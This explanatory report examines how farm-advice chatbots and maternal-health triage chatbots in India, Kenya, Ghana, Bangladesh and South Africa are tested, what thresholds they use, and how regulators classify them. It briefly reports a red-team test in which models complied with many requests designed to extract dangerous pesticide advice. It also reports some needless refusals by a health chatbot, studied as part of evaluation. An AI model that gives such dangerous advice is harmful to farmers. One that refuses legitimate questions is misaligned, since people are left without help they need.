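Farmers usually get an app's advice directly, with no extension worker to catch a mistake. Developers of farm services describe their checks in some detail, including who vets the documents and who writes the test questions, but they rarely publish the score below which they would not have launched.

### How the software answers, and which mistakes cost most

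Most AI farm advisers look up information in a library instead of relying only on what the language model learned in training. The non-profit Digital Green built the library for its service, FarmerChat, from manuals, government documents, crop tables and transcripts of training videos. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the service worked at the time. The software identified what the farmer wanted to know, split the question into smaller ones, and found and ranked passages that seemed to match. A language model then wrote a reply from the highest-ranked passages.

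This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a developer correct bad advice by replacing a document. It can still fail if the search finds the wrong passages or the model misuses correct ones. In a test of more than 1,000 questions, on average 71% of the material the search found was relevant. One reply about a coffee disease confused late blight with bacterial blight.

The most damaging mistakes concern pesticides, diagnoses and planting dates. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* gives the example of imidacloprid, an insecticide that farmers should mix at 0.5 ml per litre of water. A farmer who was told to use 5 ml would make the spray ten times too strong, which could damage the crop and pollute the surrounding land. If the spray is too weak, the farmer pays for a treatment that doesn't control the pest.

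A wrong diagnosis can leave a farmer worse off than no advice, because she may pay for a spray that doesn't kill the actual pest and still lose just as much of her crop.

Bad advice on when to plant affects the whole field. Seedlings that come up after an early shower may die in the dry spell that follows, and the farmer then has to buy seed again. If she waits too long, the crop has less time to grow.

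Even an agronomist often can't tell whether a reply is right without knowing more about the farm. Collis and colleagues found it difficult to write useful test questions with a single correct answer. The best advice might depend on what grew in the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied, and which products she can find and afford. Loukides notes in *Generative AI for Farming* (2024) that two farms a mile apart can have completely different soil and drainage. "A bag of rice" might mean 10 kilos to one farmer and 5 to another. Advice also goes out of date because pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years.

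### How Digital Green checks FarmerChat

Digital Green's first safeguards were official documents and human intermediaries. India's agriculture ministry validated everything in the chatbot's library, according to *Digital Green*, an article by OpenAI, which supplied the language model. Digital Green gave the chatbot to extension agents before offering it to farmers, so that someone with training would see each answer first. More than 4,500 agents in Kenya and India were using it by January 2024.

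The second safeguard weakened as the service spread. Loukides reported that by June 2024 farmers were increasingly using FarmerChat themselves. FarmerChat now has nearly 600,000 users, according to *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, a survey report by the research company 60 Decibels. The ministry's approval applied to the documents, so it couldn't guarantee that the model would use them correctly.

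Digital Green also checks the replies in other ways. It tests the software on "golden" questions, which have expert-approved answers, and in 2024 its staff were reading 15% of the usage logs. FarmerChat had received about 300,000 queries in the previous year, so 15% would be 45,000, or about 180 every working day. The total has since passed 1.5 million, 15% of which would be 225,000.

Singh and colleagues also had a language model score replies for "faithfulness", meaning how well each statement matched the passages the search had found. Nearly 80% of replies scored above 0.7 out of 1, which the researchers called high accuracy, and about 10% scored below 0.3. For relevance to the question, 67% scored high and 18% scored low. These bands don't define which results would be unacceptable. A reply can also get full marks for faithfulness and still be wrong if it accurately repeats an outdated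 manual.

FarmerChat left about a quarter of questions unanswered, two-thirds of them because its library lacked the information. Not answering avoids recommending a wrong dose, but the farmer still has to decide what to do about her crop.

### The 2026 fine-tuning study

The fine-tuning study compared replies with experts' knowledge instead of with retrieved passages. Four experts in Bihar, each with five to ten years' experience, corrected answers to farmers' questions. Software then split the 11,966 approved answers into separate facts, such as a dose or a date, about nine per answer. The researchers trained several models on these facts and tested them on questions not used in training.

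In this study, recall is the share of the experts' facts that a reply includes, and precision is the share of the reply's facts that match the experts'.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, without extra training | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained on about 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o, trained on about 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7% | 54.9% |
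| Llama 3 8B, without extra training | 13.4% | 94.2% |

The trained GPT-4o Mini gave about half of the advice an expert would have given, nearly twice as much as before training. The experts compared pairs of replies to 308 questions and preferred the trained model's reply in 203. Llama had by far the best precision because it gave very little advice, so a developer who set a threshold for precision alone could choose a model that leaves out most of the advice. These are old models, and current ones would probably do better.

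A reply can include a true fact that the experts left out, so a precision of 53% doesn't mean that 47% of the advice was wrong. The researchers therefore also checked replies to 200 pesticide questions for direct contradictions of the experts. They found about three with the trained system and six with ordinary models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doses more than twice the recommended amount appeared at most twice in any version.

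The study defends trading precision for recall on the grounds that omitting a safety precaution or a dose is riskier than adding a slightly inaccurate recommendation. That judgement doesn't suit every kind of fact. A farmer who isn't told the dose may read the label or ask someone, but one who is told the wrong dose may put it straight into her sprayer. Leaving out a warning to wear gloves is different, because she may never know that anything is missing.

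Scores also varied by topic. On a measure that combines recall and precision, the trained GPT-4o Mini averaged 61.1% on irrigation but only 22.7% on when to harvest vegetables. A system could therefore meet any threshold set for the overall average and still do poorly on a question some farmers depend on.

Digital Green's reviewers excluded from its training data any answer that recommended a banned pesticide or omitted a required safety instruction. But neither this study nor the earlier accounts of FarmerChat give a numerical acceptance threshold for releasing the service. The trained models were also experimental and separate from the service farmers were using, which relied on searching documents.

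In the 60 Decibels survey of 450 Kenyan users, 99% considered the advice trustworthy, 87% said they had no good alternative, and about 70% had applied some of it in the previous month. When interviewers asked about recent questions, two-thirds of farmers said they had acted on the reply, but in a fifth of those cases, what they described doing didn't match the advice at all. These farmers may have misunderstood, adapted or misremembered the advice, so even a perfectly accurate app wouldn't guarantee the right treatment in the field.

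### Five pilots and the search for a common test

The five Gates-funded pilots in Kenya and Bihar tried to build a shared test of farm knowledge. Agronomists picked some questions themselves and took others from 28,896 that users had asked. They wrote reference answers in English to 114 of the questions, then rated several language models' replies for correctness, completeness, relevance, practical usefulness and clarity. Every model scored very highly, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

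A team could use that result to choose the cheapest model, but it is much weaker evidence about what farmers hear, because the test used clean English text. In Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, one group trained a speech recogniser on recordings from more than 500 farmers and got very good transcripts. Performance was much worse when the group fed those transcripts into translation software, partly because different programs used different accent marks on the same letters.

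In the survey of more than 800 users of the pilots, 33% said the information was hard to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. About 30% of respondents had a university degree or similar qualification, a higher share than among small farmers generally, so the proportion of small farmers who would find the information hard to understand is probably above 33%. Collis and colleagues report no minimum score for launch. They advise developers to release a basic version early, since real users expose problems that don't appear during development. Early release does reveal such problems, but the first users bear the risk of mistakes.

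Kpodo, Jagannath and colleagues report in *Beyond the model*, an article for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), that most projects test farm advisers with their own questions and criteria, which makes results hard to compare. IFPRI belongs to CGIAR, a global network of farm research centres, two of which helped to build one of the Bihar pilots. The article proposes testing the language model, the whole system as farmers use it, and the way an organisation manages risks. Testing only the model's knowledge would miss some of the problems users have with an app. When the non-profit Precision Development tested one app, users couldn't easily find the button for changing the language because they tapped the label beside it.

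AI AgriBench, a public benchmark, compares chatbots and farm services on 416 questions. According to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*, more than 20 agronomy professionals reviewed nearly 1,000 questions and answers to produce the set. Three language models grade the replies. The questions come from American university publications, so they are of limited use for judging advice to a farmer in Bihar with half a hectare and no soil test. The benchmark ranks systems but has no pass mark, and IFPRI's article doesn't propose one.

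### Limiting errors by rule

Some developers use rules to limit particular errors instead of relying on a good average score. In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* checks each new draft against a database of approved pesticides and then sends it to an extension officer. During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 replies and accepted 116 (86%), 14 of them with only trivial changes. They corrected the other 19, and 16 of those corrections concerned the choice or dose of pesticide.

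On these figures, about 9% to 21% of drafts would need a real correction. The true share may be higher, because officers were learning to use the system and weren't answering farmers with crops at risk. In the survey, officers recalled problems in nearly half of cases.

An average officer supports 1,481 farmers. If each farmer asked one question a month, the officer would have about 70 replies to check every working day. To reduce this work, the designers store approved replies and reuse them for similar questions. In a simulation with 1,240 invented reports, the software reused a stored reply 60% of the time. At that rate, the officer would have about 28 new drafts to check each day.

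The software reuses a stored reply only if the crop, pest and growth stage match exactly and the similarity score between the old and new cases reaches a threshold of 0.83. Location makes up 60% of the score and the description of the damage makes up 40%, so if the location matches perfectly, the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575 out of 1. A farmer may therefore receive a reply that an officer approved for a different kind of damage.

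The designers chose 0.83 because a lower threshold let the service reuse more replies but led to more breaches of the pesticide rules, while a higher one slowed the service down. In the simulation, 94% of replies followed the rules, compared with 62% when the language model answered alone. A second language model judged these replies. In an earlier check, it had missed three of the 19 replies that officers had corrected, so some of the 94% may have broken a rule.

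The Bangladeshi system KrishokTech applies its rules without an officer. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes four points at which the software can stop or change an answer. A farmer who asks which pesticide to use on yellow spots, without naming the crop, gets a question back. If she types "potato" but sends a photo of a rice leaf, she has to confirm which crop she means. If she asks about paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller, the software gives her the number of a farm call centre. Finally, it deletes any dose that official guidance doesn't support.

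| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the crop | 200 farmers' questions, 30 of which named no crop | Stopped all 30 and let the other 170 through |
| Confirm the crop | 454 pairs of text and photo that conflicted, 454 that matched | Caught 453 conflicts, with no false alarms |
| Refer dangerous requests | 85 risky requests in informal or indirect wording, 15 harmless ones | Referred all 85 and none of the 15 |
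| Delete unsupported doses | 118 wrong doses inserted into good answers, 38 unchanged answers | Deleted 114 and rejected no good answer |

Without the step that converts informal spellings into standard terms, the software caught only one of the 85 risky requests. The developers wrote those requests, and farmers may phrase theirs differently. Fifteen harmless requests are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate, which could be as high as 18%.

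Reza and colleagues also tried 280 requests designed to get dangerous advice. With neutral instructions, the model complied with 147. Safety instructions cut this to 30, and the rule that refers dangerous requests would have stopped 17 of those. The remaining 13 show why deleting bad doses can't be the only check, since a reply with a correct dose can still name the wrong disease or recommend spraying a field that doesn't need it.

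The two designs fail in different ways. An officer can notice that a recommended product isn't sold locally, as Ghanaian officers did when they added brand names, but an officer with 70 drafts to read will probably miss some problems. KrishokTech works at any hour and deletes the same wrong dose every time, but it covers only six crop groups, and when it deletes a dose, the farmer still has to find the right one. Neither project has shown that its rules save crops or published the error rate at which it would withdraw the system.

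### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead. Researchers from the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, produced them by combining two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European weather centre, with historical rainfall records. They had tested models on past monsoons to see which predicted the start of the rains better than local historical averages.

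This comparator makes sense because farmers already know roughly when the rains come. Suppose lasting rain starts in a particular week in three years out of ten. A forecast based on history gives a 30% chance every year. A model gives 50% in half of the years and 10% in the other half, and the rain starts as often as it predicts in each half. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the rain starts that week and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The historical forecast scores 0.21 and the model scores 0.17, an improvement of 19%.

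A forecast with a better score doesn't help every farmer. Suppose a farmer would lose 6,000 rupees per hectare by sowing before a dry spell and gain an extra 2,000 by sowing on time. By the same formula used for deciding when to treat a patient, she should sow only if the chance of avoiding a dry spell is at least 6,000/8,000, or 75%. Neither forecast ever reaches 75%, so the better one wouldn't change her decision. Her neighbour has a pump and would lose only 1,000 rupees in a dry spell, so his threshold is 33%. He would always wait if he used the historical forecast, but with the model he would sow that week in half of the years.

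The 2025 monsoon was a good test of the forecasts because it reached southern India early and then stalled for about three weeks. The forecasts anticipated the pause, according to the University of Chicago. An earlier trial in the state of Telangana also gave some evidence that farmers would act on such forecasts. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land.

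The researchers chose the models and the test, and the ministry decided to send the results. In practice, a forecast had to beat the historical averages to be accepted. One success in a difficult year is encouraging, but mistakes in a regional forecast are harder to recover from than mistakes in a chatbot. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time misleads different farmers on different days, while a wrong forecast for one region can lead hundreds of thousands of neighbours to sow in the same bad week and then compete for the same replacement seed.

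### Bharat-VISTAAR

In February 2026, India's agriculture minister launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a national AI adviser that farmers can reach by app or ordinary phone call. The Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR, 2026) reports that a director at one of the government's farm research institutes described it as a round-the-clock "digital agriculture expert". Its voice assistant is called Bharati, and Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Cooperation has also been promoting it.

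Bharat-VISTAAR draws on scientific advice from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, the national weather service and state agriculture departments. It covers crops, pests, weather, prices and ten central government schemes, according to *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), an article by the government think tank NITI Aayog. It began in Hindi and English. In November 2026, the government of Telangana took a step towards offering it in Telugu, according to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

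The headline figure of more than 140 million connected farmers is a poor measure of how many use the system. The same article estimates that India has 110 million land-owning farmers, so the figure probably covers everyone the system could serve, or whose records it can access. The article doesn't report how many have asked a question.

Neither ICAR nor NITI Aayog reports any test of the answers' accuracy or a minimum accuracy the service had to reach. Using official sources makes some errors less likely, but experience with FarmerChat suggests that a service can still give poor answers when its source documents are good. An independent test would be feasible because Digital Green has published its expert-checked questions and answers from Bihar in Hindi and English, the languages in which Bharat-VISTAAR began. However, a developer could also train on them to raise its score.

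Kisan Sarathi, an existing government service that connects farmers with ICAR's scientists, could act as a comparator. It had 29.5 million registered farmers and 4,767 scientists in June 2026, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). With about 6,200 farmers for each scientist, it couldn't answer everyone often. But the ministry could send the same few hundred questions to both services and have agronomists grade the replies without knowing which service each came from.

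### Apps with something to sell, and evidence of harm

Some organisations that give farm advice also profit from what farmers buy. Separate groups in the Kenya and Bihar pilots included DeHaat, which sells seeds, fertilisers and pesticides; IFFCO Kisan, part of a large fertiliser cooperative; and DigiFarm, which has offered farmers supplies on credit. AI AgriBench has Bayer Crop Science, a pesticide and seed maker, among its founders, and its members also include several providers of the kind of service it ranks.

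None of this shows that the advice is biased. Sellers know what is in stock, and farmers often can't follow advice because they lack money or supplies. An app that can deliver the right product on credit solves that problem, which a charity's chatbot cannot do. The danger is that a seller earns nothing when the best advice is to wait because the pests are still below the economic injury level.

Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss a bias towards recommending products. If most test questions ask how to treat a pest, an app that always recommends a suitable product will score well. A fairer test would include fields that need no spray and count how often the app recommends one anyway. It would also check whether the app names a cheaper product or a non-chemical method when one would work. According to Loukides, FarmerChat's policy is to emphasise local solutions such as compost, though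 it does recommend commercial fertiliser.

Human checks don't remove the problem. When officers in Ghana corrected drafts, they sometimes added the brand names of pesticides. This helps farmers when they buy pesticide, but it also gives pesticide companies a reason to try to win over the officers. There is no evidence that companies did this in Ghana.

The evaluations of FarmerChat, the Kenya and Bihar pilots, Pezego and KrishokTech describe many wrong answers but no case in which a farmer lost her crop because of one. None of the projects followed fields to harvest, so the evaluations don't show that such losses are rare. Penda's clinics, by contrast, had incident reports and follow-up calls through which managers could hear about harm. A farmer whose maize fails after a bad recommendation may blame the weather, the seed or herself, and the developer will see only that she has stopped asking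 questions.

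## Health helpline chatbots

Most messages to a maternal health helpline are routine questions, such as which foods contain iron or whether mild back pain is normal at 24 weeks, and a mediocre answer rarely does much harm. The severe errors come from the few messages about heavy bleeding, a seizure or a baby that has stopped moving, because a reassuring reply can keep a woman at home. A helpline's most important operating threshold is therefore the one for escalation. It determines which messages the software answers and which go to a human or get a fixed emergency reply.

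### How the Indian chatbot sorts messages

Jha and colleagues tested a chatbot called MATRI. It runs on the WhatsApp platform of Nivi, a health technology company, and serves women in several Indian states in English, Hindi and Assamese. It classifies each message as an immediate emergency, a case that needs same-day care, or an ordinary question.

Suppose the pregnant woman with a headache and swollen feet writes to it. Her message goes through up to four steps:

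1. The software looks for words that reveal whether she is pregnant, has recently given birth or is asking about a newborn. If it finds none, it assumes she is pregnant.
2. It compares the message with written patterns for danger signs, such as chest pain or soaked pads. It ignores a match if a word such as "no" or "never" comes shortly before it.
3. If no pattern matches, it measures how closely an English translation of the message resembles each of 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A similarity of 0.50 or more counts as an immediate emergency, and 0.30 or more as a same-day case.
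4. Unless it has already found an immediate emergency, it retrieves passages from maternal health guidelines, and a language model writes an answer. The model must label the urgency of the message before it writes anything else, and an urgent label triggers an escalation.

The published examples of the patterns pair a severe headache with trouble seeing, which she hasn't mentioned, so her safety may depend on the last two steps. The cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.30 apply to a score for how alike two sentences are. A doctor can calculate a treatment threshold from benefits and harms because it is a probability of illness, but the team has to set these cut-offs by trying different values on labelled messages and counting the errors.

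In an immediate emergency, the woman gets only a fixed reply telling her to seek emergency care at once. Other fixed replies give phone numbers to suicidal users and victims of domestic violence. The replies existed only in English at first, so in the early tests a correct escalation could have produced a warning that a Hindi speaker couldn't read. The team concluded that the live service needed translations.

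The partner organisations said they would rather the chatbot refuse some valid questions than answer dangerous ones wrongly. This preference doesn't set a limit on how many valid questions the chatbot can refuse.

### What the 150-case test found

In the March 2026 version of their study, Jha and colleagues reported a test with one message for each of 150 invented patients. The chatbot caught 78 of the 90 urgent cases and wrongly escalated nine of the other 60.

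| Expert's label | Messages | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate emergency | 45 | 43 (95.6%) |
| Care needed the same day | 45 | 35 (77.8%) |
| Not urgent | 60 | 9 (15.0%) |

With only 45 cases in each urgent group, the true rates could plausibly range from 85% to 99% for immediate emergencies and from 64% to 88% for same-day cases. The later test in three languages gave similar results, 97% and 80% respectively.

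The gap between the two groups is reassuring only if the same-day cases are much less dangerous, which depends on how the experts classified symptoms. Under MATRI's rules, a baby moving less than usual is a same-day case, and the chatbot misses about one in five cases in that group. Noora Health, the other Indian helpline, classifies the same symptom as an emergency from the second trimester.

A chatbot can also escalate a case but understate its urgency. In the three-language test, the chatbot escalated 131 of the 135 immediate emergencies but told 14 of those women to seek care the same day instead of at once. It therefore gave the right level of urgency in 117 of the 135 emergencies, or 87%.

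### From the test to real traffic

Urgent cases made up 60% of the test. If they made up 2% of messages on a live helpline (an assumed figure), every 1,000 messages would include 20 urgent ones, resulting in about 17 correct alarms and three misses. The other 980 messages would result in 147 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would fall from 90% to about 11%.

| Urgent messages per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
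|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, as in the test | 520 | 80 | 60 | 90% |
| 150 | 130 | 20 | 128 | 50% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 147 | 11% |

The software makes errors at the same rates in every row, but the usefulness of its alarms depends on the share of messages that are urgent. When 2% are urgent, the chatbot works better than either telling every woman to seek care or telling none to, as long as a missed case is between about 8.5 and 310 times as bad as a false alarm. When 10% are urgent, the range is about 1.4 to 68. Of these two settings, a charity that considers a missed case five times as bad as a false alarm should therefore act on the alarms only when 10% of messages are urgent.

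Noora Health's figures suggest that 2% may be much too low for some services. Jagga and colleagues report that its software sorted 152,421 messages between June 2026 and the publication of their paper, and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as mistakes. If the nurses were right about the rest, at least 15% of all messages described emergencies. Noora's users include women with high-risk pregnancies and parents of babies who have been in special care, so the proportion would probably be lower for a general pregnancy helpline.

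False alarms may also be rarer in real traffic than in a test. In Noora's own test, the software wrongly flagged about 26% of non-urgent messages. At that rate, false alarms would have made up more than 20% of live traffic, but nurses marked only about 3% of messages as false alarms. Some of the gap may exist because busy nurses didn't correct every mistake, and clinicians have improved the rules since the test. But real users also send many plainly harmless questions, which are easier to sort than test messages.

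MATRI's results on real messages suggest that the estimate of 147 false alarms per 1,000 messages is probably too high. Jha and colleagues ran it on 781 questions that users had previously sent to the platform. At the test's false-alarm rate, it would have wrongly escalated more than 100 of them. It gave a fixed reply to only 17, and three experts judged 15 of those decisions correct, including all four emergency escalations. The other two were needless refusals. The experts did not check the remaining 764 questions for missed emergencies, so nobody knows whether the estimate of three misses is too high or too low.

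The live chatbot also differs from the one tested. Jha and colleagues tested a version built on GPT-4-Turbo, whereas the service that opened in January 2026 started with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a randomised pilot, women given the new chatbot sent 58% more messages about specific symptoms than those given the platform's older question-answering system. This may mean that more women are asking about danger signs in time, but it also gives the chatbot more chances to miss one.

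### Experts disagree about what is urgent

Sensitivity measures agreement with an expert's labels, and experts don't always agree with each other. At Noora, two clinicians judged whether each of 769 real messages described an emergency, and they agreed on 83% of them. The senior clinician decided the rest. Software that matched one clinician on every message would still have disagreed with the other on about one in six.

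Neither clinician could rely on an established test. *KinyaMed* (2026), which describes a system for sorting patients' written messages by urgency, reports finding no validated instrument for that task in any language. A World Health Organization manual on emergency triage, for example, is for health workers examining a child in person, and the validated protocols for telephone triage are for nurses who can ask questions.

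Experts also disagree about the quality of ordinary answers. When three maternal health experts rated MATRI's replies for medical correctness, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.45. An AI judge that scored all 781 replies agreed with the experts less, with a kappa of 0.31. An early version of that judge marked the chatbot down for admitting uncertainty and treated India-specific guidelines as errors. A team relying on that version could have rewarded the confident answers the chatbot's partners feared.

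Spelling makes the sorting harder. Of the Hindi messages that *Script Gap* analysed, 83% were in Roman letters. The table shows how four leading models, on average, labelled real emergencies.

| Model's label for an emergency | Indian scripts and Nepali | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Not enough information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |

If a nurse follows up every message in the middle row, the models miss fewer emergencies written in Roman letters than in native scripts. But they put a quarter of the harmless messages in Roman letters into that row, twice the share in native scripts, so the nurse would have many more people to contact. If nobody follows up, about a third of emergencies in either script get no urgent response. Converting Roman letters into the native script before sorting closed most of the gap in overall accuracy.

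### PROMPTS and MomConnect

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs a text-message service called PROMPTS. According to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the software gives each message a topic and a priority and answers about 86% automatically. Trained clinical agents, who work around the clock, handle the rest and reply to high-priority messages within a minute. In Medical Xpress' *New AI tool helps provide better care to pregnant women in Kenya* (2023), Jacaranda reports that an agent phones a woman within an hour if her message is flagged. The two times may differ because one is for a text reply and the other for a call.

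It is not possible to tell from the published accuracy figures how many emergencies PROMPTS misses. *A Continual Pre-Training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (Zhang et al., 2023) reports a weighted F1 score of 0.774 for its sorting model, TRIM-AI. F1 combines precision and recall, and the weighted score gives each category influence in proportion to its size, so a model could score well while doing badly on rare emergencies. In field tests, TRIM-AI was about 17% more accurate than the previous model at recognising high-risk conditions, and it cut the help desk's workload by about 12%.

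According to a workshop summary from the AAMC Center for Health Justice, an American research centre, TRIM-AI passes a message to an agent if the model's confidence is below 0.75 and sends an automatic reply if it is above. Raising this threshold would send more messages to agents, but it would not help a woman whose message the model had misclassified with great confidence.

MomConnect, South Africa's national maternal health service, uses a tool that matches a woman's question against expert-approved answers and offers her the closest five, rather than writing a new answer. If none of them helps, she can ask for a person. *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa* (Verma, 2022) reports that the right answer was among the five about 65% of the time in past conversations. The non-profit Praekelt.org, which runs the helpline with the government, had set an acceptance threshold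 of 50%.

The mistakes that threshold allows can be easier to notice than the bad answers in the Utah test, where the limit was a much stricter 5%. A woman who asks about vaccines and gets five articles about breastfeeding can see that the search has failed, whereas a fluent wrong answer gives her no such clue. The lenient threshold is less suitable for questions about danger signs. If she writes that her baby is moving less and the tool offers an article about normal movements, she may look no further.

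MomConnect's developers added a separate check that searches such messages for urgent keywords. When it finds one, it tells the woman to contact her nearest health provider and moves her up the queue. Keywords are unreliable because people describe the same symptom in many ways. Noora's clinicians had to list 745 phrasings to cover 184 symptoms.

### When the help desk sets the threshold

When Verma wrote, MomConnect had three operators, who received more than 1,200 messages on busy days, and women could wait hours for a reply. In an eight-hour shift, that volume leaves an operator at most 72 seconds per message. If the matching tool settled 65% of the questions, operators would have nearly three and a half minutes for each remaining one. Praekelt's 50% threshold is easier to understand given this workload, because even a tool that is often wrong could free the operators for urgent cases.

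PROMPTS handles more than 5,000 help-desk messages a day, according to *PROMPTS*, a profile by AI4D, a programme that supports AI projects in developing countries. If 14% still go to agents, the agents have about 700 to answer each day. Assuming, for illustration, that each takes five minutes, that is 58 hours, or about seven eight-hour shifts. If the software answered only 80% automatically, agents would have 1,000 messages to answer, which would take more than ten shifts.

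A threshold that ignores such limits can make care slower for the women it is meant to protect. Suppose nurses can answer 170 escalated messages a day, and the software escalates 164, including 17 of the day's 20 emergencies. Lowering the threshold catches one more emergency but adds 60 false alarms. The nurses now receive 225 messages a day and fall another 55 behind each day. After a week, a new message has to wait more than two days. The software now catches 18 emergencies a day, but all of them wait in the queue unless the nurses can pick out the worst cases.

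Noora's first system was meant to catch as many emergencies as possible, but the number of false alarms became a bottleneck, which was one reason the team replaced it. When the team later ran the old system on 147 real emergencies, it missed 64. The new one missed 28, though a slightly higher share of its flags were false alarms. The improvement came mainly from giving the software the rules that clinicians follow, so a helpline short of nurses can do more than raise or lower its cut-off for flagging emergencies.

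The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. Noora's nurses answer all the medical messages, so a flag mostly changes the order in which they read them. Even at 11% precision, reading 164 messages to find 17 emergencies is much quicker than reading 1,000. MATRI has no nurse to check its alarms, so each false one may send a healthy woman to hospital. Its operators could lower the cut-off without adding to their own work, but more women would then queue at the clinic.

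In helplines with human agents, staff capacity seems to limit how many messages the software can escalate, however much weight managers give to a missed emergency. PROMPTS and MomConnect both present a lighter workload as a benefit of their software, and Noora rebuilt its system partly because of false alarms. But none of these services has published a calculation that derives its cut-off from its staffing.

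Users also can't always reach a counsellor when they need one. IDR, an Indian online magazine about development, describes a reproductive health chatbot, Disha Didi, that passed difficult questions to a counsellor by text chat. The counsellor was often online when the user wasn't. The charity that runs the chatbot switched to a phone helpline open from 7am to 7pm, so a girl who writes at night has to wait until morning to speak to someone.

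### After the warning

Escalating a message helps only if the woman gets care. Jacaranda reported that 85% of the women whose messages were flagged went to hospital. More recently, AI4D reported that the service routes 90% of high-risk cases to hospital care, though this may not mean that all of those women arrived. Without a comparison group, neither figure shows how many would have gone anyway.

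The trial by Vatsa and colleagues recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 Kenyan health facilities. Half of the facilities offered PROMPTS, and the other half served as a comparison group. The offer had no significant effect on the trial's overall measure of whether women sought care for danger signs. The share who sought care for their own danger signs after birth rose from 14% to 16%, but there was no clear change for danger signs in pregnancy or in newborns. More than half of the women who weren't offered the service had already sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy, which left less room for improvement.

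However, the trial is a weak test of the escalation threshold. It assessed the whole service, including reminders and general advice, among all the women invited, many of whom may never have reported a danger sign by text. Most of the trial took place before TRIM-AI went live in June 2022, and it was too small to detect effects on health. Results from trials of Noora's and MATRI's chatbots are not yet available.

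Some women can't act on a warning. In the Kenyan trial, 31% of women had no access to a motor vehicle to get to hospital, and only 27% could easily find 2,000 shillings (a little under $20) to treat an illness in the household. The researchers recruited them at antenatal clinics, so women who never reach one are probably worse off.

Of the 20 women with urgent symptoms in every 1,000 messages, MATRI misses about three. If 85% of the women it correctly warns go to hospital, as in Kenya, nearly three more stay at home despite the warning. Improving the software's sensitivity from 87% to 95% would bring one or two more women to hospital, and so would persuading or helping 95% of those it correctly warns to go. A charity that can fund only one of these might save as many lives with a transport fund as with a better model.

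In Kakamega County, Jacaranda has connected PROMPTS to an ambulance company. *Faith's Story*, from Jacaranda Health, describes a woman who texted about bleeding early in pregnancy. The reply advised her to go to hospital and offered an ambulance, which arrived 20 minutes later. Waita and Bwire (2024), in *Leveraging private sector partnerships to sustainably connect high-risk mothers to emergency transport*, report that the partnership connected 1,371 women to care in ten months, or four or five a day, and cut response times by 90%. Sending ambulances also makes false alarms more expensive. At 11% precision, ambulances would make more than nine trips for each real emergency, so a service that sends them needs either a stricter threshold than one that sends a text or an agent who checks the message first.

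## Who has the authority to approve, change or withdraw a system

Developers and deployers chose most of the thresholds described so far. A regulator can overrule them only if the software falls under a law that the regulator enforces. For health software, that is usually the law on medical devices, but there is no equivalent law for crop advice.

### What makes software a medical device

Whether medical device rules cover a product depends mainly on its intended use, which is what the manufacturer says it is for. India's regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organization (CDSCO), looks for the intended use in labels, instructions and promotional material, according to its *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026). Two companies could therefore face different rules for the same chatbot if one advertises it as a guide to healthy eating in pregnancy and the other as a way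 to recognise danger signs.

The Indian rules don't cover wellness software as long as its stated purpose doesn't mention diseases or disorders. A helpline that only suggests iron-rich foods might be exempt. One that checks messages for signs of dangerously high blood pressure is sorting patients by urgency, which is a medical purpose. Calling the service educational may not exempt it, because that exemption covers only software intended solely for teaching, training or education.

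CDSCO puts devices into four risk classes, from A (low) to D (high). Software that sorts patients by urgency is in class B if the condition is serious and class C if it is critical. CDSCO may also treat a serious condition as critical if the users are laypeople with no professional to help them. A symptom chatbot that patients use without a nurse could therefore be in class C, while the same software used by a nurse is in class B. The guidance on scope and risk classes sets no maximum error rate for any class.

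CDSCO released the final guidance on 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). The article describes the guidance as an account of rules that date from 2017, so a chatbot isn't exempt just because it launched before July 2026.

American law adds a test of whether a professional can check the advice. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of that exclusion. Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one of them rules out software that analyses medical images, so chest X-ray software is a device. Another requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't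 have to rely primarily on the software (quoted by the law firm Covington, 2026).

AI Consult would arguably qualify for this exclusion, since it gives clinicians a reason with each alert. Some reasons are much easier to check than others, though. A clinical officer can see at a glance that she hasn't recorded a temperature, but if the alert is about a drug being unsafe in early pregnancy, she has to know that already or look it up while patients may be waiting.

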